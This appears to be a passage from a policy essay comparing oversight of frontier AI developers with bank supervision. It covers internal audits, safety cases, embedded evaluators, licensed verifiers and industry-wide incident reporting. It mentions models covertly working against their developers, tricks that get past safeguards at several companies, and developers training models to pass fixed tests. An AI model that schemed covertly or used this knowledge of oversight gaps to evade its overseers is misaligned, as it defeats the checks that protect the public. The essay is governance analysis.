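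Failures may spread across AI companies at least as easily as across banks. Mehta lists what developers share, including training data, cloud providers, software tools, tests and employees who move between them. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may work on another's. Banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure such links, and nobody yet measures them in AI. The checking is also concentrated. METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a danger its methods cannot detect could go unnoticed at both.

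AI also changes faster than lending. Basel II required banks to base their default estimates on five years of data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, five years of AI data would cover about 16 releases, and most of it would describe models that developers had since replaced.

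Trading is a closer comparison, since a firm's positions can change completely in a day. But traders mostly buy and sell things that already have a price history. UBS still misjudged its mortgage securities by relying on that history, and a new AI model may have abilities with no history.

### Withdrawing relief in time

A supervisor may hesitate to withdraw a bank's permission to use its own model, because the bank may then need more capital at once, perhaps during a crisis when investors are least willing to provide it. An AI developer can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers. The developer would lose revenue but should not become insolvent overnight. Withdrawing permission is therefore easier in AI, but only while the model stays on those servers, because nobody can recall a model after the developer has published its weights or a thief has copied them.

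Someone also has to notice the danger and be willing to act. Noticing it took OpenAI about two months in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that Credit Suisse's supervisor had broad powers and had expressed concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Stock exchanges avoid such hesitation by halting trading automatically when prices move by a preset amount. A regulator could likewise end a developer's relief automatically after, say, one break-in.

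### Internal audit and safety cases

A developer's track record cannot show that its risk of catastrophe is low, so most proposals would have someone examine how the developer assessed that risk. The check closest to the company is an internal audit unit that reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Gomez and colleagues divide the unit's work into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how the model really behaves. At the level of the surrounding systems, they would check security, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they would check who can approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach those people.

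Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because both attackers' methods and models keep changing. They expect findings about governance to last longest. A governance audit might have found that a warning from one OpenAI team in May 2026 had not reached the leaders of incident response.

Gomez and colleagues suggest pairing a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists, so that insiders handle the most sensitive material. That is a good reason for a board to want internal audit, but a weaker reason for a regulator to relax a rule, because the internal auditors would still work for the company. Yearly internal reviews did not stop German banks from understating their risks.

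A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest version is that the model isn't capable of serious harm, and it no longer works once the model is. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Apollo Research, an outside assessor working with OpenAI, is testing four claims of this kind, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

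- Training did not reward models for covertly working against their developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it when OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A developer writes its own safety case and can leave out awkward evidence. The second and third claims also depend on not having found something, which may only mean that nobody looked in the right place. But a written argument gives a reviewer something definite to reject. For example, METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's size and wording made it poor evidence about overall risk.

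### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders are more likely to find missing evidence if they work inside the company. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. In November OpenAI reached agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

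OpenAI gives its outside assessors less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. An assessor who can't choose whom to interview may never meet an employee who noticed a warning. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

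*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have friends at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Other evaluators have financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares such arrangements to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

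Publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and does not seek to approve whole reports.

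Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this criticism and propose giving evaluators what bank supervisors have. All developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own evaluator. An evaluator with a concern would take it to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could stop a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed environment.

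Developers could agree to this by contract before any law required it. New York's banks once did something similar through their clearing house, which examined members and suspended or expelled those that failed. But Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Until one does, embedded evaluators are closer to investigators than to supervisors. They can still be useful, as METR was when it published its account of the Hugging Face attack without any power over OpenAI.

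### Licensed verifiers and supervised self-regulation

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring every leading developer to have a qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its risk reports. Someone would have to decide which evaluators are qualified. In Mehta's summary of the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023, the government would license private regulators to compete for developers' business. It would set the outcomes these regulators had to achieve and audit their work.

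Thomas objects that the government could judge the private regulators' results only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. But the government could repeat a sample of their tests, which would cost much less. A harder problem is that developers could choose the most lenient regulator. The government would have to revoke the licences of regulators that missed serious dangers, and if catastrophes are rare, it may take decades to identify those regulators.

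Thomas prefers the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Congress would make every large AI developer join a similar body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. The body could require particular tests before a release, fine a developer that skipped them and suspend its model. A new federal agency would approve the rules and could overrule the body's decisions. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them later.

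The scheme's main attraction is that membership would be compulsory. A developer that tests for longer loses customers to rivals that do not, and the scheme would require all of them to meet the same standard. Embedded evaluators cannot ensure this, because each company invites them on its own terms.

A dozen rich and powerful companies might also use the body to write lenient rules for themselves. Thomas replies that so few members would be easy to monitor, that independent directors would sit on the board alongside the companies, and that the industry already influences policy by lobbying in private. The first two replies are reasonable, if the agency is willing to overrule the members. The third shows only that the present arrangement has the same fault. FINRA's record is only somewhat reassuring, since Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud from a broker-dealer it supervised. Thomas also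 reports that the SEC has consistently found that the model's benefits outweigh its weaknesses, but the SEC relies on FINRA for much of its work.

### Monitoring the whole industry

All these schemes deal with one developer at a time. Mehta proposes borrowing from the parts of Basel III that address risks building up across many banks. Developers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control in the systems they use internally. A government coordinator would look for patterns, such as one method of evading safeguards that works at two companies, and pass each report to specialists who had agreed in advance how to respond.

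Requirements would tighten when the industry's models were improving quickly and relax when progress slowed, much as regulators can raise banks' capital requirements during a credit boom. The requirements would be extra tests, outside audits, isolated networks and slower releases. Mehta would also count the hours experts had spent trying to break each model, giving less weight to hours when their access was limited. With his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's inner workings counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary customer access.

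Mehta acknowledges that such figures would be estimates built on other estimates, and that ratios and buffers copied from banking could give false assurance. He proposes testing them in a voluntary pilot and correcting them before anyone depends on them. Developers would also publish a score calculated from standard tables beside their own, which would expose large gaps between the two. In banking, the output floor limits similar gaps. These precautions are a fair defence of an experiment, but they would not justify lighter rules for a developer with a good score. The reports would be useful even if the scores were not, because two companies facing the same attack could learn of it from the coordinator. The reports would also give the government sensitive information about private companies, and Mehta wants the law to restrict its use.

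### The case against detailed official rules

Even if developers' self-assessments are doubtful, officials may not do better. Thomas notes that a rule designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Governments rarely move that fast. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later the definition of which incidents companies had to report was still not settled.

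Officials may also know too little to write good technical rules. Even the EU, which has gone furthest in regulating AI directly, leaves the technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry, according to Thomas. Developers can also exploit fixed tests by training a model to pass a published test or releasing one that falls just below a threshold, much as banks exploited fixed risk weights.

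These are strong arguments against laws that specify which test to run or which safeguard to use. They are weaker against rules about who must see the results, how soon a developer must report an incident and who can stop a release, since those questions change little from one model to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step, and publish how long it took to build each model and how long outsiders took to check it. An outside supervisor would measure both times, because a developer could make its building time look shorter or longer by choosing when to start counting. Such a rule might last through several generations of models, but a developer could satisfy it with a shallow review unless someone outside the company decided what counted as finished.
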